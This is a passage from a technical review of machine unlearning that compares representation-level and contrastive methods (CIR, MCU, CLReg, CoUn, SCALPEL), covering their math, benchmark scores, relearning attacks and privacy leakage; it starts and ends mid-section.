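MCU alone lowers accuracy after the attack by only 1.3 to 3.8 points, but adding it to CIR lowers accuracy by 3.3 to 8.5 points more than CIR alone. CIR's filter on the update provides most of the robustness, and changing the loss also helps. The paper describes the benefit of SAM as limited, but CIR with SAM gives the best result on cybersecurity. The table has no error ranges, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

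Some of the recovery under CIR may also be a return to chance accuracy rather than relearning, because the model starts at 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. To account for this, the paper compares models with nearly the same accuracy before the attack, and MCU's advantage remains. On cybersecurity, a CIR model rose from 23.6% to 38.9%, while a model with both methods rose from 23.9% to 32.6%.

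A further control tests whether it matters which components the loss ignores. Removing the mean and the leading components on top of CIR gave 31.6% on cybersecurity after the attack. Removing the same number of middle components gave 36.9%, and removing random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR alone. The order was the same on biology, with smaller gaps. Like RepSelect's band experiment, this control changes only the choice of directions, and both experiments favour keeping unlearning away from the dominant directions.

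The two methods differ more in how they find those directions. Removing the mean separately can be important for MCU. Without that step, accuracy on biology after the attack rose to 35.4%, a worse result than with CIR alone. RepSelect works well without centring.

Even when CIR filters the weight update, most of the change in the hidden states lies along dominant components. A weight edit can therefore avoid common directions at each layer while its combined effect across layers still shifts later hidden states along them, so a loss on representations could help.

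The paper tests this with an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on T. Someone with the original weights would have no reason to do this, but the test shows how much the activations on some facts reveal about the others. On cybersecurity, the attack raised the accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model. Accuracy after the attack reached only 35.8% with CIR and 28.7% with CIR and MCU combined.

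## Contrastive losses that separate forget from retain representations

CIR and RepSelect keep the weight update away from features that forget and retain texts share. A contrastive loss is instead meant to reduce this sharing, by training the model to represent forget texts differently from retain texts. Tang and Khanna's method, CLReg (contrastive representation regularisation), does this for language models. It borrows from contrastive learning, a way of training networks to produce useful representations. Two earlier methods had adapted contrastive learning to unlearning in image classifiers.

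### Alignment and uniformity

Contrastive learning trains a network by comparing each example, called the anchor, with a positive, which should get a similar vector, and with negatives, which should get dissimilar ones. A positive is often an altered copy of the anchor, such as a different crop of the same photograph, so the data doesn't need labels. The negatives are usually the other examples in the batch.

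Let $a$, $p$ and $n_j$ be the vectors of the anchor, the positive and the negatives, all scaled to length one so that a dot product is a cosine. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{a \cdot p/\tau}}{e^{a \cdot p/\tau} + \sum_j e^{a \cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that must pick the positive from all the candidates. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the closest negatives dominate. Suppose one negative has a similarity of 0.7 to the anchor and another 0.1. At $\tau = 0.5$, the closer one receives 77% of the weight that the gradient puts on negatives, and at $\tau = 0.1$ it receives nearly all of it. The fixed length also matters because, without it, the network could lower the loss by making every vector longer once the positive was the most similar candidate, without changing any angles.

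Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, identified two properties that this loss rewards. Alignment means that the two vectors of a positive pair lie close together. Uniformity means that the vectors of all the data spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. They measure them as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - p \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\lVert u - v \rVert^2}$$

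where $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of two independently drawn examples, and lower values are better. A network that gave every input the same vector would have perfect alignment and the worst possible uniformity. Wang and Isola prove that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}[a \cdot p] + \mathbb{E}_u\big[\log \mathbb{E}_v\, e^{u \cdot v/\tau}\big]$$

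The first term rewards alignment, and the second rewards spreading the vectors out.

Ordinary contrastive learning treats all the data alike. Unlearning requires deciding which pairs of representations should move together and which should move apart, and the two methods for classifiers differ on this.

### Two destinations for a forgotten image

*Contrastive Unlearning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that training places a classifier's training images deep inside the region of their class, while new images of the same class tend to land nearer its boundary. To make the classifier forget an image, the method pushes the image's vector out of its class until the classifier treats it like a new image.

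They use the labels to choose the pairs. For a forget image with vector $z$, let $P$ be the retain images of the same class and $N$ those of other classes. Rearranged, their loss for this image is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{\tau\,|N|}\sum_{k \in N} z \cdot z_k + \log \sum_{k \in P} e^{z \cdot z_k/\tau}$$

Lowering the loss draws the image towards the other classes and away from its own. Ordinary contrastive learning with labels does the reverse, but Lee and colleagues still call the images in $P$ positives and those in $N$ negatives.

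The loss also moves the retain images towards or away from the forget image. To move them back, Lee and colleagues add the normal classification loss on the retain images in each batch. They stop training as soon as accuracy on the forget images is no higher than on test images, because continuing would teach the classifier to get the forget images wrong.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, a ResNet-18 made to forget 500 random images still classified 81.7% of them correctly, compared with 81.9% of the test images. These figures are close partly because the method keeps running until they match. A membership inference attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data, is a more independent check. It labelled 60.9% of the forgotten images as training data, close to the 63.3% for a network retrained without them and far below the 91.1% for images that had stayed in the training data. But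 the ResNet-18's test accuracy was almost three points lower than the retrained network's 84.7%.

When the task is to forget a whole class, no retain image has the same label, so $P$ is empty and only the pull towards other classes remains. Lee and colleagues replace the sum over $P$ with the constant $|N|$, which they say dampens the pull. But a constant inside the logarithm adds a fixed amount to the loss without changing its gradient, so any damping must come from elsewhere, such as the stopping rule.

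In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without any trucks, then tested it on the missing images. It classified 69.3% of the trucks as automobiles, 13.5% as aeroplanes and 12.6% as ships. When they instead left out a random tenth of all the images, the retrained network still recognised 97.4% of the missing trucks, because it had learned from plenty of others. In both cases, the network grouped the missing images with the retain images they most resembled, and CoUn tries to make an unlearned network do the same with forgotten images.

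CoUn never trains on the forget images. It applies a contrastive loss to retain images only, with two altered copies of the same image as the positive pair and the rest of the batch as negatives. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, about 25 of the negatives for a truck are also trucks, and the loss pushes them away from it all the same. This can drive images out of their own cluster and towards similar ones, which would ruin the classifier. A classification loss on the labels therefore holds the retain images in place:

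$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}$$

Nothing holds the forget images, so they drift towards whichever retain images they resemble.

After unlearning the truck class, CoUn classified 69.6% of truck images as automobiles, almost the same share as the retrained network. But plain fine-tuning on the retain images did so for 70.3%, so this case is weak evidence for the contrastive term. Forgetting a random tenth of CIFAR-100 is harder. Khalil and colleagues averaged each method's gap from the retrained network over four measures (accuracy on retain, forget and test images, and success in a membership inference attack). The average gap was 1.4 points for CoUn, 1.7 for the best competitor and 3.4 for fine-tuning. CoUn's test accuracy was 72.9%, below both the retrained network's 75.6% and fine-tuning's 76.8%.

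The CoUn paper also argues theoretically that CoUn misclassifies forget images more often than retain images. It derives an upper bound on the error rate that is looser for forget images. A looser upper bound doesn't imply a higher error rate, so the paper's experiments have to support this claim.

Khalil and colleagues criticise the earlier method for forcing forget images out of their clusters, which they say causes many misclassifications and harms the classifier. The stopping rule partly addresses this criticism, since more than four fifths of the forgotten images kept their correct label. The objection to the direction of the push is harder to answer, because the loss pulls a truck towards the frogs and the automobiles with equal weight, whereas a retrained network places hardly any trucks among the frogs.

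### What labels provided

Both methods depend on class labels. Lee and colleagues' method uses them to determine which retain images a forget image is pulled toward and which it is pushed away from. CoUn uses them to keep the retain clusters apart while the representations of the forget images shift. Labels also make progress easy to check, because a classifier's accuracy on forgotten images can be compared with its accuracy on new ones.

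The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has no class label, so no label specifies whether it belongs with a sentence about Madrid that is similar in form and subject. Tang and Khanna list this lack of clear labels among the added difficulties of contrastive unlearning in language models, along with the models' size and the requirement that the result behave like a retrained model. CLReg uses the only label that every text has, which is whether it belongs to the forget set or the retain set.

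CLReg therefore moves forget texts to a different place than CoUn does. A model that had never learned France's capital would probably still represent a question about it much like a question about Spain's, just as the retrained classifier put trucks among the automobiles. CLReg pushes the question about France away from all retain texts, including the one about Spain. Tang and Khanna defend this by arguing that an unlearned model should behave like a retrained one but doesn't need to have the same hidden states, and that separating forget and retain representations can make that behaviour easier to reach.

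### How CLReg builds its pairs

For each batch of forget and retain texts, CLReg takes these steps:

1. Pair each forget text with a paraphrase. For TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote five paraphrases of every question in advance, with instructions to keep all names, numbers and dates. The answer stays the same, and each training step draws one of the five at random.
2. Run both versions through the model and take the hidden states of the last layer. Apply dropout to each version separately, which sets a random share of the entries to zero. The share comes from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05, limited to the range from 0 to 0.2.
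3. Average each text's hidden states over its tokens and scale the result to length one. This gives the anchor $a$ and the positive $p$.
4. Do the same for the retain texts, without dropout, to obtain the negatives. In Tang and Khanna's experiments each anchor had 32 of them.

MUSE has no paraphrases, so the positive there is the same passage with different dropout. Averaging over hundreds of tokens should remove most of the dropout noise, leaving the positive almost identical to the anchor. If so, the attraction has little effect on MUSE, and the loss mainly pushes forget texts away from retain texts.

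Tang and Khanna chose the last layer because they expect knowledge specific to the forget set to be high-level and encoded late in the network. But the model computes its logits from the last hidden state, and Kim and colleagues found that a fact's answer can be complete many layers earlier. Training could therefore satisfy a last-layer loss, like a logit-level loss, by changing the last few MLPs and leaving the earlier hidden states unchanged.

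### The loss and its alternatives

Let $m_{ij} = a_i \cdot p_i - a_i \cdot n_j$ be the margin by which anchor $i$ is more similar to its positive than to negative $j$. With $B_f$ forget texts and $B_r$ retain texts, the main version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{B_f B_r} \sum_{i,j} -2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

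Tang and Khanna call it DPO-style after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers. NPO also derives from DPO. Here the positive replaces the preferred answer, and the retain text replaces the rejected one.

InfoNCE is an alternative to the DPO-style loss. With a single negative, the two are the same apart from the factor $2\tau$, because dividing the top and bottom of the InfoNCE fraction by $e^{a \cdot p/\tau}$ turns the InfoNCE loss into $-\log \sigma(m/\tau)$. They differ only with several negatives. Each negative's weight then depends on the other negatives under InfoNCE, but only on its own margin under the DPO-style loss. In the earlier example, where the positive has a similarity of 0.9, the closer negative gets 77% of the weight under InfoNCE and 70% under the DPO-style loss. Adding the same loss with retain texts as anchors and forget texts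 as negatives makes either version symmetric.

CLReg doesn't work alone. It adds the contrastive loss to those of an existing method:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} + \gamma\, L_F + \alpha\, L_R$$

For example, the forget loss $L_F$ could be SimNPO's and the retain loss $L_R$ could be the ordinary next-token loss on retain texts. Tang and Khanna fixed $\lambda$ at 1 in their main experiments, but for each method and benchmark they searched over five temperatures, both forms of the loss, and the symmetric and one-sided versions.

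The combined loss needs a separate forget term because the forget and retain representations can separate without any forgetting. Sondej and Yang's objection to cosine losses also applies here, since the last layers could add the same large vector to the representation of every forget text. This would lower the contrastive loss but leave the original content intact.

The loss also permits a different solution, which would merge all forget texts into one vector and erase the differences between them. This is possible because only retain texts serve as negatives and no term keeps forget texts apart. In Wang and Isola's terms, CLReg keeps alignment but drops uniformity within the forget set. Tang and Khanna don't claim that separation alone removes knowledge, and they suggest cutting out the separated part of the hidden states as future work.

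### One step for one anchor

The DPO-style loss is simple enough to differentiate by hand. For one anchor and one negative,

$$\ell = -2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = a \cdot p - a \cdot n$$

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(x)$ is $-\sigma(-x)$, so $\partial \ell/\partial m = -2\,\sigma(-m/\tau)$. The factor $2\tau$ in the loss cancels the $1/\tau$ from the chain rule. Since $m$ changes with $a$ at the rate $p - n$,

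$$\nabla_a \ell = -2\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\tau}\right)(p - n)$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the anchor to

$$a' = a + 2\eta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\tau}\right)(p - n)$$

The factor $\sigma(-m/\tau)$ is close to 1 when the anchor is much more similar to the negative than to the positive, and shrinks as the margin grows. Taking the dot product with $n$ gives

$$a' \cdot n - a \cdot n = 2\eta\,\sigma\!\left(-\frac{m}{\tau}\right)(p \cdot n - 1)$$

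This is negative unless $p$ and $n$ are equal, because two different unit vectors have a dot product below 1. The same calculation with $p$ shows that $a' \cdot p$ rises by exactly as much as $a' \cdot n$ falls.

Suppose the anchor, positive and negative are unit vectors in a plane at 0, 10 and 30 degrees, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The margin is $0.985 - 0.866 = 0.119$, and $\sigma(-0.238) = 0.441$. The difference $p - n$ is $(0.119, -0.326)$, so the anchor moves from $(1, 0)$ to about $(1.052, -0.144)$. This vector has length 1.062 and must be rescaled to length one, because CLReg compares only unit vectors.

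| Similarity of the anchor to | Before the step | After the step | After rescaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| the positive | 0.985 | 1.011 | 0.952 |
| the negative | 0.866 | 0.839 | 0.790 |

The anchor moves away from the negative both before and after rescaling. Before rescaling, it seems to approach the positive only because the vector has grown; the value of 1.011 would otherwise be impossible. After rescaling, the anchor points at −7.8 degrees, almost 18 degrees from the positive instead of 10.

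This happens because a vector of fixed length can only turn. The positive pulls the anchor anticlockwise with strength $\sin 10° = 0.17$, and the negative pushes it clockwise with strength $\sin 30° = 0.5$. The push is stronger, so the anchor turns away from both. The loss still falls because the margin grows from 0.119 to 0.162. So "towards the positive and away from the negative" describes the step before rescaling, but not always the change in angles.

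If the positive and the negative are swapped, the update increases the anchor's cosine similarity to the negative. With the negative at 10 degrees and the positive at 30, the same step lowers the dot product with the negative from 0.985 to 0.951. After rescaling, however, the anchor is at 11 degrees, and its similarity to the negative is above 0.999. Tang and Khanna state that this similarity strictly decreases whenever $p$ and $n$ differ, but their proof covers only the dot product before rescaling. With angles below 90 degrees, the exception requires a negative that is closer to the anchor than the positive is. This should be uncommon when the positive is a paraphrase, but it is most likely where forget and retain texts are heavily entangled.

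### Many negatives

With 32 negatives, the anchor moves away from a weighted average of them. Write $w_j = \sigma(-m_j/\tau)$ for the weight of negative $j$ and

$$\bar{n} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The negatives most similar to the anchor get the largest weights, and the gradient is proportional to $-(p - \bar{n})$. Tang and Khanna show that a step lowers the anchor's dot product with $\bar{n}$ if and only if

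$$\cos(p, \bar{n}) < \lVert \bar{n} \rVert$$

For a single negative, the right-hand side is 1, so the condition holds whenever $p$ and $n$ differ. The average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, which makes the condition stricter. For example, if two equally weighted negatives lie 60 degrees to either side of the positive, their average has length 0.5 and points in the same direction as the positive. A step towards the positive is then also a step towards the average negative.

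Tang and Khanna logged the condition during training, and it held in 94% of the anchor updates (16,660 of 17,728). On average, $\cos(p, \bar{n})$ was 0.34 and $\lVert \bar{n} \rVert$ was 0.56. They treat this as a regularity rather than a guarantee. The condition is easier to meet once the sets have separated, because the positives then have little similarity to the retain texts. These figures combine all updates, so we can't tell from them whether the failures came mostly at the start, when entanglement was highest. Even when the condition holds, it concerns only the average, so the anchor may still move closer to some individual retain texts.

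### Shared weights move the other vectors too

The analysis moves the anchor's vector directly and holds the positive and the negatives fixed. Training can't do that because it changes the shared weights that produce all of these vectors.

In the earlier example of two capitals, let the French sentence be the anchor and the Spanish one a negative. Because they share a feature, an update that shifts the anchor's output by 10 units shifts the negative's by 9 in the same direction. The outputs move apart by only one unit, and the sentence the model should keep moves almost as far as the one it should forget.

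The loss also has a gradient with respect to the negative $n$, equal to $2\,\sigma(-m/\tau)\,a$, so unless the code blocks it, training also pushes the retain text's representation away from the forget text's. In the worked example, a step of the same size would turn the negative by almost 20 degrees, compared with 7.8 for the anchor, so the loss can move the retain text more than the forget text. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with images and relied on the classification loss to move the retain images' representations back. CLReg relies on the base method's retain loss, which normally constrains the model's output on retain texts but not their hidden states.

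An earlier version of the paper, *From Logits to Latents*, presented the theory as showing that contrastive updates increase the separation between the forget and retain sets. The proof assumes that separation depends only on the average similarity between forget and retain texts. This excludes MMD, which also depends on similarities within each set, and the Wasserstein distance, which depends on the best pairing of texts. In the current version, Tang and Khanna describe the analysis as motivation and limit it to a single update step. They acknowledge that it doesn't establish where many steps lead, how far the retain representations move or whether the model loses any knowledge. They base their claim of reduced entanglement on their experiments.

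## What contrastive separation achieved in tests

Tang and Khanna tested five unlearning methods with and without CLReg: Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and PDU, which treats unlearning as constrained optimisation. They ran each method on TOFU (with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), on MUSE's books and news articles (with Llama-2-7B) and on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (with Zephyr-7B). Adding CLReg raised their combined score for forgetting and retention in all 25 comparisons, by between 0.004 and 0.326.

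### How the combined score works

Take one measure of forgetting, such as the probability of a forgotten answer. Let $m_0$ be its value before unlearning, $m_u$ its value afterwards and $m_{\text{ref}}$ its value for a reference model trained without the forget set. Progress on this measure is

$$\mathrm{Prog} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{|m_u - m_0|}{|m_{\text{ref}} - m_0|}\right)$$

The harmonic mean of the progress values on all measures is the forget score $F$. A second harmonic mean combines it with $U$, the model's performance on material it should keep:

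$$S = \frac{2FU}{F + U}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so thorough forgetting can't make up for heavy damage. WMDP has no reference model, so Tang and Khanna use the 25% accuracy expected from guessing.

Because progress is capped at 1, the score doesn't penalise a method for forgetting more than the reference model. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 before unlearning and 0.1 in the reference model, lowering it to 0.1 or to 0.0001 counts equally as complete progress. On MUSE's books, SimNPO with CLReg got a forget score of 1 with continuations that had zero word overlap with the original text, although a model that had never seen the books would surely match a few common words.

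TOFU's forget quality is an exception because it is a p-value that falls whenever the model differs from the reference, in either direction. But Tang and Khanna use its logarithm in their forget score, so a model with a small p-value can still score well. With Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO with CLReg had a p-value of 0.002 and a forget score of 0.97. Of the ten TOFU runs with CLReg, only Gradient Difference on the 3B model exceeded the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.52. The other nine models were still statistically distinguishable from the reference.

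### Large gains and small ones

Each cell gives the combined score without and with CLReg.

| Benchmark | Gradient Difference | NPO | SimNPO | UNDIAL | PDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 8B model | 0.665 → 0.722 | 0.742 → 0.766 | 0.774 → 0.813 | 0.701 → 0.722 | 0.702 → 0.717 |
| TOFU, 3B model | 0.684 → 0.770 | 0.686 → 0.727 | 0.713 → 0.787 | 0.617 → 0.634 | 0.646 → 0.677 |
| MUSE, books | 0.411 → 0.738 | 0.432 → 0.464 | 0.740 → 0.749 | 0.361 → 0.481 | 0.616 → 0.643 |
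| MUSE, news | 0.476 → 0.563 | 0.526 → 0.534 | 0.461 → 0.572 | 0.507 → 0.511 | 0.479 → 0.497 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.640 → 0.669 | 0.551 → 0.584 | 0.633 → 0.674 | 0.456 → 0.464 | 0.464 → 0.495 |

The median gain is 0.031. The largest gain, for Gradient Difference on the books, came from better forgetting, as word overlap with the original passages fell from 0.356 to 0.005. Tang and Khanna had set the weight of the method's own forget loss to only 0.01, so the contrastive term probably caused most of this drop. This suggests that pushing the last hidden state away can by itself stop a model from reciting a text. On TOFU with the 8B model, adding CLReg to Gradient Difference reduced forgetting (the forget score fell from 0.868 to 0.778) but also did much less damage to the model's utility, which rose from 0.539 to 0.674.

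Some of the smaller gains may have causes other than CLReg. Tang and Khanna ran UNDIAL without a retain loss, but included one, with a weight of 0.1, when they added CLReg. On TOFU, UNDIAL's forget score fell with CLReg on both models, so its whole gain came from utility, which a retain loss would also raise. For NPO on WMDP, they reported a gain after halving the weight of the retain loss.

The base methods were tuned first, and then up to 20 further settings were searched for each combination with CLReg. On TOFU, 14 of 16 variants of NPO and SimNPO with CLReg beat the plain method, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky choice. But one of the other two scored 0.711, below plain SimNPO's 0.774.

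Each of the main results comes from a single run. Tang and Khanna repeated the SimNPO comparison on the 3B model with three random seeds and found a gain of 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003, which is strong evidence for that combination. But scores also vary for reasons other than the seed. When they reran Gradient Difference on MUSE's news data from publicly released weights, its score without CLReg was 0.506 instead of 0.476, which would cut the gain from 0.087 to 0.057. Plain SimNPO on the 3B model scores 0.724 in one of their follow-up tests and about 0.690 in another. These differences are as large as the median gain, so the smallest gains in the table are weak evidence that CLReg helps.

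### How far the representations moved

CLReg separated the two sets. With SimNPO, the entanglement score fell from 20.2 to 5.9 on TOFU with the 8B model, and from 92.2 to 11.1 on MUSE's news data. With NPO, the score fell less, from 22.3 to 17.3 on TOFU with the 8B model. The 2-Wasserstein distance and the maximum mean discrepancy also showed more separation. The January 2026 version of the paper gives values for NPO and SimNPO with CLReg on the 3B model that are identical to five decimal places, so at least one of them is probably a copying error.

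To check that the retain texts stayed in place, Tang and Khanna plotted the representations with UMAP, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. On TOFU, the forget texts spread to coordinates of about ±30 while the retain texts stayed within about ±5. UMAP doesn't preserve distances reliably, so the plots can't show how far the retain texts moved.

In one case, strong separation occurred with little forgetting. After plain NPO on MUSE's books, the entanglement score was 0.36, far below any value on TOFU, but the forget score was only 0.37. The forget texts in MUSE's books are novels and the retain texts are wiki pages about them, so the two sets probably differ in style from the start.

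### Whether the knowledge is gone or only moved

Separating the forget and retain sets might only gather the forgotten knowledge in one place. If training separated them by adding the same large vector to the representation of every forget text, someone with the weights could estimate that vector by subtracting the average retain representation from the average forget representation. CLReg would then have made the knowledge easier to find, and the entanglement score wouldn't show it.

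Tang and Khanna largely concede the point, and now describe CLReg as an aid to the base method, which removes the knowledge. They argue that separation makes the removal easier and more lasting.

A two-stage experiment tests the first half of this claim. Tang and Khanna first separated the representations without any forgetting loss, then ran an unmodified base method on the resulting model. This model unlearned better than a control that used the same amount of computation. The second stage had no contrastive term, so the benefit must come from how the first stage changed the model. This fits Wybitul and colleagues' finding that unlearning does less damage in less entangled models. However, the experiment doesn't answer the objection, because the base method could still hide a well-separated fact instead of erasing it.

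Tang and Khanna tested the second half of the claim with a relearning attack, fine-tuning each unlearned TOFU model on 40 of the 400 forgotten questions for 64 steps. At eight points during fine-tuning, they measured the probability of the answers to all 400 questions. They rescaled this probability so that 0 was its value just after unlearning and 1 its value before unlearning, then took the average height of the recovery curve. For SimNPO on the 3B model, CLReg lowered this average from 0.33 to 0.23, with a decrease for every seed. CLReg also slowed recovery for Gradient Difference, but not for NPO.

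The curves with and without CLReg met within the 64 steps, and Tang and Khanna conclude that CLReg slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. Their average gives more credit for delaying relearning, because they measure after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and four of the seven intervals fall in the first 8 steps. Sondej and colleagues score RepSelect at the attacker's most successful epoch, so a delay doesn't improve the score. The test may also overestimate robustness because models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning.

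### Privacy leakage

MUSE introduced a measure called PrivLeak to check whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the forget set. It uses a membership inference attack that compares forget texts with similar texts that the model never saw. Let AUC be the share of such pairs in which the forget text looks less familiar to the model. Then

$$\text{PrivLeak} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_u - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ref}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ref}}}$$

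where $u$ is the unlearned model and ref the reference. A negative value means that the forget texts still look familiar, so the model has unlearned too little. A positive value means that they look stranger than texts the model has never seen, which also gives them away.

CLReg moved PrivLeak closer to zero in 14 of the 20 TOFU and MUSE comparisons. The best result was for SimNPO on the 3B model, where PrivLeak went from −62.0 to −3.7. Several of the 14 changes were negligible, such as NPO's move from −92.7 to −92.5 on the news articles.

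In two tests, CLReg moved PrivLeak past zero and left it further away than before. For SimNPO on TOFU with the 8B model, PrivLeak went from −48.7 to +55.0. If the reference model's AUC is 0.5, an attacker could pick out the forget text in about 74% of pairs before CLReg, because it looked familiar, and in about 78% afterwards, because it looked strange. For Gradient Difference on MUSE's news articles, PrivLeak went from −87.8 to +99.7, and the same calculation gives a rise from 94% to almost 100%. For SimNPO on the same articles, it went from −90.6 to +88.7, which is slightly closer to zero, but the leak is about as large as before.

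Tang and Khanna attribute the Gradient Difference result to the weight $\lambda$ on the contrastive loss, which they had fixed at 1. They reran that comparison with other weights:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivLeak | −87.6 | −78.4 | +25.8 | +89.0 | +99.7 | +91.5 |
| Retained knowledge | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.466 | 0.455 | 0.410 | 0.326 |
| Combined score | 0.506 | 0.508 | 0.557 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.481 |

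A weight of 0.3 gives nearly the same combined score as a weight of 1, with a much smaller leak and almost no loss of retained knowledge. Tang and Khanna therefore recommend a weight of 0.2 to 0.3 where privacy matters most.

The reply is convincing for this combination, but the advice is hard to apply. PrivLeak changes by about 100 points between weights of 0.1 and 0.3, so a small error in the weight could leave a large leak. Finding the right weight requires a reference model, or at least comparable texts that the model wasn't trained on. Even with an average near zero, some forget texts could still look like training data while others look unusual compared with untrained text.

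### Incoherent answers and repeated requests

A high CLReg weight also makes the model's answers about forgotten material less coherent and more repetitive. Tang and Khanna had SimNPO models answer all 400 forgotten questions and scored the answers with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is coherent. The average was 0.87 without CLReg, 0.89 at a weight of 0.3, 0.59 at the default of 1 and 0.48 at 2. At the default weight, a single repeated four-token sequence accounted for 47% of all four-token sequences, compared with 6% without CLReg. None of the models refused to answer.

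A model trained without these authors would give plausible wrong answers, so repetitive text clearly departs from the goal. The combined score doesn't reflect this and is highest at the default weight (0.785, compared with 0.766 at 0.3), because repetitive text doesn't contain the forgotten answer either.

The incoherence also raises a doubt about the relearning test, since an attack may have to restore fluent answers before it can restore the facts. Tang and Khanna reply that incoherent output wouldn't produce resistance to relearning. They don't support this directly, but one of their results helps their case. At a weight of 0.3, where the answers were coherent, the average height of the recovery curve was 0.21, lower than at any other weight they tried. At a weight of 2 it was 0.25. These are single runs, but they don't suggest that raising the weight makes forgetting last longer.

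The damage seems to be limited to the forgotten material. Adding CLReg to SimNPO changed no score by more than 1.2 standard errors on 13 general measures, including tests of mathematics, programming and common sense. The largest drop, from 45.1% to 41.5%, was on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems.

CLReg needs a higher weight when a model receives repeated unlearning requests. Tang and Khanna sent four requests to a model trained on MUSE's news data, each starting from the result of the one before. With SimNPO alone, the retained-knowledge score fell by 37% between the first request and the last, from 0.475 to 0.298. With CLReg added at its default weight, it fell by 3%, from 0.423 to 0.410. Over the same requests, SimNPO's forget score rose from 0.556 to 1, while CLReg's fell from 0.839 to 0.604. The combined scores ended close together, at 0.460 for SimNPO and 0.489 for CLReg,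 so CLReg retained more knowledge partly by forgetting less. With a CLReg weight of 0.3, retained knowledge collapsed to 0.103 at the third request, so the weight that suits privacy and coherence for a single request could badly damage a model that has to handle several.

### Layers, negatives and running time

Tang and Khanna tested CLReg at the 1st (last), 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th layers from the end. For SimNPO on the 8B model, the combined scores were 0.813, 0.762, 0.788, 0.803 and 0.795, respectively. The last layer scored highest and the 4th from the end lowest, with a partial recovery at earlier layers, although Tang and Khanna interpret the results as a decline towards earlier layers. The forget score was highest at the earliest layer tested.

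The difference between the last layer and the thirteenth from the end is only 0.018. That difference might be worth accepting if separation deeper in the network lasted longer, but the layer comparison covers the combined score and PrivLeak, which don't measure how long separation lasts.

The number of negatives hardly mattered. On TOFU with the 3B model, SimNPO scored 0.724 without CLReg, 0.803 with one retain text per anchor and 0.807 with all 32. Using the eight retain texts most similar to the anchor gave 0.811, while eight random ones gave 0.808. Tang and Khanna suggest that the number and similarity of the negatives only change how strongly the loss pushes, and that the score isn't sensitive to this. CLReg also gained little from contrasting a forget text with its closest neighbours rather than random ones, although shared features should cause the most trouble there. All TOFU questions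 have much the same format, so the choice of negatives may matter more on other datasets.

CLReg's main extra computation is one forward pass on the paraphrases. Ten epochs of SimNPO on the 8B model took 249 seconds with CLReg and 175 without. For most methods, CLReg increased training time by between 34% and 49%. UNDIAL took about 85% longer because the code didn't store its hidden states and had to recompute them.

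### Other methods that use contrast

The word "contrastive" refers to several different ideas. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) came out before CLReg. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) use contrast at inference. They train one small model with the forget set and another without it, then use the difference between the two to steer the large model's output. In *Learn while Unlearn* (2024), the "contrastive" step trains the model on texts from the same category as the forget texts but about other things, so that it keeps its general ability to write such texts. Neither *UCD* nor *Learn while Unlearn* pushes hidden states apart.

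SCALPEL, published in September 2026, is closer to CLReg, but it uses the contrast to find what to remove. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, build it on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_q z_q\, d_q$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_q$ is the direction for feature $q$ and $z_q \geq 0$ is how active that feature is. Training an ordinary autoencoder to reconstruct hidden states accurately rewards it most for capturing large, common components, so it can easily merge a feature for one invented author into a broader one. In one layer of a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues measured the energy (squared length) along the three leading directions of the retain and Wikipedia texts. They then removed those directions from the forget texts and measured the energy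 along the three leading directions of what remained. The first three directions had 329 times as much energy as the second three.

SCALPEL adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the features of tokens from different texts about the same author, including paraphrases and translations into another language and back, and pushes them away from those of tokens in retain and Wikipedia texts. SCALPEL also reserves a block of features for what all texts share. Zehavi and colleagues choose which features to remove by dividing each feature's average activity on texts about the target author by its average activity on the background texts. The mean ratio for the five best features was 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with the contrastive loss and 24.5 with the separate block for shared features.

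When the model runs, SCALPEL subtracts the selected set $S$ of features from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \alpha \sum_{q \in S} z_q\, d_q$$

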